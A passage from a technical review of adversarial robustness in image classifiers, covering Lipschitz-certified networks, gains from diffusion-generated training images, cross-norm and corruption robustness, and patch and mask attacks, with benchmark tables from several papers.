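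$$r(x)=\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

Here $F_y(x)$ is the highest score and the maximum is the second-highest. If $L=1$, a lead of 0.2 certifies a radius of 36/255, the smallest ℓ2 limit commonly used in this field. The certificate is deterministic and takes one forward pass.

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid $L$ for almost any network without attention layers, but for an ordinary network the product is so large that the certified radius is close to zero. Designers therefore keep each layer's constant at or near 1 and use a training loss that favors a large margin for the correct class.

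In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl and colleagues added EDM images to the training of four certifiable CIFAR-10 networks. They used sets of 1, 5 and 10 million images from those released by Wang and colleagues, and kept the share of real images at 0.3. For each network design, the table compares the best result with generated images to the best result without them, across all the training lengths, network sizes and set sizes they tried.

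| Network | Certified limit | Without generated images | With generated images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 34.25% | 37.53% | 3.28 |
| SortNet | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.72% | 41.78% | 2.06 |
| LOT | ℓ2, 36/255 | 64.53% | 69.05% | 4.52 |
| GloroNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 65.21% | 68.12% | 2.91 |

The paper's largest gain on CIFAR-10 is 5.28 points, for a SortNet without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network in training to prevent overfitting. That network does badly without generated images, so a SortNet with dropout is the fairer baseline. The same caution applies to CIFAR-100, where a SortNet without dropout rose from 9.20% to 17.28%, while the other three designs gained between 1.1 and 3.6 points.

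Training with generated images raised both clean and certified accuracy by almost five points in the largest LOT network. The certified radii hardly changed, so the network mainly classified more images correctly. In the SortNet without dropout, clean accuracy stayed the same, but the radii grew for both correct and incorrect predictions.

Varying the number of generated images between 1 and 10 million made little difference, but longer training helped, as it does in adversarial training. The smallest LOT network gained 2.7 points from generated images with 200 epochs and 4.3 with 600. Robust overfitting cannot explain these gains, because even without generated images, certified accuracy at the end of training was on average less than half a point below its peak.

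Hu and colleagues obtained a larger gain with a bigger network, 8.9 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, its certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 39.0% with real images alone to 50.1% with three generated images for every real one. They also tested parts of the procedure separately:

| Change to the procedure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an improved DDPM with EDM, no filtering | +0.5 | +0.8 |
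| Filter out the 20% of EDM images with the lowest scores | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| Use three generated images per real one instead of one | +1.6 | +1.6 |

The classifier that scored the images was trained on 940 million outside photographs, so the procedure does use some outside information. Filtering had only a small effect, which suggests that this information contributed little. Filtering helped more on CIFAR-100, probably because the generator more often produces an image of the wrong class when there are 100 classes.

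The 2026 successor to this work is Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*. Their network replaces convolutions with simple shifts of the image features, which makes much larger certifiable networks practical. They trained it with the generated images of Hu and colleagues and compared it with BRONet, a 2025 design by Lai and colleagues. These are certified accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| ℓ2 radius | BRONet, real images | BRONet, with generated images | LipNeXt, real images | LipNeXt, with generated images |
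|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 70.6% | 78.3% | 73.2% | 79.2% |
| 72/255 | 57.2% | 67.4% | 58.8% | 68.0% |
| 108/255 | 42.5% | 54.5% | 43.3% | 54.9% |

Generated images raise LipNeXt's certified accuracy by 6.0 points at the smallest radius and 11.6 at the largest, but raise its clean accuracy by only 3.2. They therefore mostly increase the correct class's lead over the other classes.

Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson attribute such losses to robust overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images, a network of 512 million parameters did better still, with certified accuracy of 81.7% at the smallest radius and 55.8% at the largest.

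Generated images are less essential on ImageNet, for certified robustness as well as for adversarial training. They raised BRONet's certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 37.6% to 40.7%, but a LipNeXt with two billion parameters reached 41.2% without them.

Certified accuracy remains far below accuracy under AutoAttack. The best WRN-70-16 trained with generated images withstands AutoAttack on about 85% of CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ2 limit of 128/255, while LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at the smaller limit of 108/255. The gap comes partly from weaker networks and partly from conservative proofs, but these figures don't show how much each contributes. The vision transformers that lead on CIFAR-10 cannot use Lipschitz-based certificates directly, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those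 of convolutional networks.

### Attacks in another norm

Certificates guarantee that stronger attacks within a threat model will fail, but an attacker may use changes that the training never covered. Huang and colleagues tested this by running ℓ2 attacks on classifiers trained only against ℓ∞ attacks.

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ threat models overlap only partly. At the usual CIFAR-10 limits, an ℓ2 attack can change up to about 250 of an image's 3,072 pixel values by more than 8 levels, and ℓ∞ training never includes changes that large.

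| Classifier | Generated images | Epochs | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None | 200 | 55.27% | 62.28% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 63.35% | 66.70% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 800 | 63.96% | 66.72% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 67.31% | 70.25% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 70.69% | 69.78% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 2,000 | 71.31% | 72.00% |

From the first row to the second, accuracy rises by 8.1 points under the ℓ∞ attack and 4.4 under the ℓ2 attack, so roughly half the gain carries over to the ℓ2 attack. The comparison is rough because the network trained without generated images also has a different depth and trained for half as long.

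Increasing the number of images from 1 million to 20 million and training for longer raised ℓ2 accuracy by another 3.5 points. Doubling the training length with 1 million images added almost nothing, which suggests that the larger set mattered. The evidence is incomplete, because nobody has reported the ℓ2 accuracy of a 2,400-epoch run with only 1 million images.

A model with more ℓ∞ robustness can have less ℓ2 robustness. The WRN-70-16 is 3.4 points ahead of the best WRN-28-10 under the ℓ∞ attack but half a point behind it under ℓ2. Under ℓ2, it is also 15 points behind the same architecture trained against ℓ2 attacks with the same number of generated images. When the attack's norm is known, training against that norm therefore matters much more than adding images.

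ImageNet shows that generated images can even reduce robustness to the other norm. Huang and colleagues used an ℓ2 limit of 2.0 there and trained each network three times:

| Classifier | ℓ2 accuracy without generated images | ℓ2 accuracy with generated images | Change under ℓ2 | Change under ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 40.01% ± 0.81 | 43.54% ± 0.18 | +3.53 | +4.94 |
| ViT-B/16 | 53.26% ± 0.23 | 50.75% ± 1.03 | −2.51 | +3.26 |

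The fall in ℓ2 accuracy for ViT-B/16 is more than twice the larger standard deviation, so it is probably real, though three runs leave some doubt. The network's clean accuracy rose by 0.9 points, so it did not fall because the network got worse at classifying ordinary images. Perhaps the generated images let the transformer adapt more closely to ℓ∞ attacks and made it less robust to other changes. Aligning its features with those of a diffusion model brought ℓ2 accuracy back up to 55.81%, so the loss is avoidable.

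The benefit carries over to weaker attacks in the same norm. At an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, the WRN-34-10 trained without generated images scored 78.58%, while the WRN-28-10 trained with 1 million of them scored 86.62%. This 8-point difference mostly reflects the WRN-28-10's clean accuracy, which was 6.5 points higher.

### Blur, noise and other corruptions

Natural corruptions come from poor lenses, bad weather, weak light or heavy compression, not from deliberate attempts to fool a classifier. Standard test sets such as CIFAR-10-C apply many kinds of corruption to the ordinary test images, and the score is the average accuracy over all the corruptions. Adversarial robustness instead concerns accuracy under the worst permitted change. The two measures can differ widely, because random noise rarely produces an adversarial example unless the noise is strong, and a blurred photograph may be much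 further from the original than any ℓ2 limit above allows.

*Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (December 2025) combined a million EDM images with style transfer. The style transfer passes an image through an encoder network, gives its features the mean and spread of a painting's features, and decodes them into an image that keeps its original shapes but has the painting's colours and textures. Siedel and colleagues drew the styles at random from 1,000 paintings.

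The classifier learns from real, generated and restyled images with an ordinary classification loss, and any alterations to the images are random. Unlike adversarial training, this method has no inner maximization, so the classifier never learns from an image altered to fool it. The results show whether generated images help against corruptions in ordinary training, but not whether they help against AutoAttack, under which classifiers trained this way usually fail almost completely.

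These are the accuracies of a WRN-28-4 on CIFAR-100. TrivialAugment applies one randomly chosen distortion, such as a rotation or a change of contrast, to each image.

| Added to training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.43% | 48.84% |
| Generated images | 80.26% | 51.96% |
| Style transfer | 78.94% | 62.27% |
| TrivialAugment | 81.85% | 65.87% |
| Style transfer and TrivialAugment | 82.09% | 70.10% |
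| All three | 82.40% | 71.56% |

On corrupted images, generated images alone add 3.1 points, compared with 13.4 for style transfer and 17.0 for TrivialAugment. When training already includes style transfer and TrivialAugment, generated images add only 1.5 points, and this gain is uncertain because each figure is the best of three runs. On CIFAR-10, generated images alone add 1.2 points on the 15 main corruptions. The 9-point gain on TinyImageNet isn't comparable, because the generator was trained on ImageNet.

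This is nearly the opposite of what happens in adversarial training, where a million generated images help greatly and conventional distortions give no further benefit. A likely reason is that distortions and style changes teach the classifier to ignore the kinds of variation that corruptions introduce. Clean generated images contain little of that variation, however many there are.

Siedel and colleagues suggest that restyling also hides the unrealistic textures of generated images, so the classifier learns from their shapes. In line with this, the best settings on CIFAR restyled generated images more often than real ones. When trained for 600 epochs with some additional distortions, the full method reached 93.54% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with about 92.8% for NoisyMix, the previous best method.

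It remains unclear whether generated images make adversarially trained classifiers more resistant to corruptions. Testing the existing WRN-28-10 models, trained with and without the images, on CIFAR-10-C could answer this.

### Attacks outside these tests

A classifier that withstands changes of 8/255 may lose almost all of its accuracy at 16/255, but the comparisons of generated images above rarely test attacks beyond the limit used in training.

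Patch attacks can change a small region of the image by any amount. A patch of five by five pixels covers 75 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image. If each of them changes by half its range, the total change has a Euclidean length of 4.3, almost nine times the usual ℓ2 limit, and each individual change is 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. The certificates above don't cover such a change, or a small rotation, which can alter many pixel values substantially while leaving the object obvious to a person.

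Training on one visible attack may not protect against a similar one. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet photographs, half of them overlaid with semi-transparent geometric masks. The classifiers became more resistant to masks with new shapes, but not to masks with new colours. The experiment used no generated images, but more images with the same masks would presumably not have helped, since the missing variation was in the masks.

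Attacks on deployed systems differ from the benchmarks in ways that can help either the attacker or the defender. An outside attacker usually does not know the network's parameters, which AutoAttack uses, but has no reason to keep changes within the limit of 8/255. As Zimmerli and colleagues note, someone trying to get a harmful picture past a content filter only needs to keep it recognisable to people. An attack on a vehicle's camera has to survive changes in distance, angle and light, but it can succeed by making an object detector misplace or miss an object. Image classification accuracy does not measure such errors.
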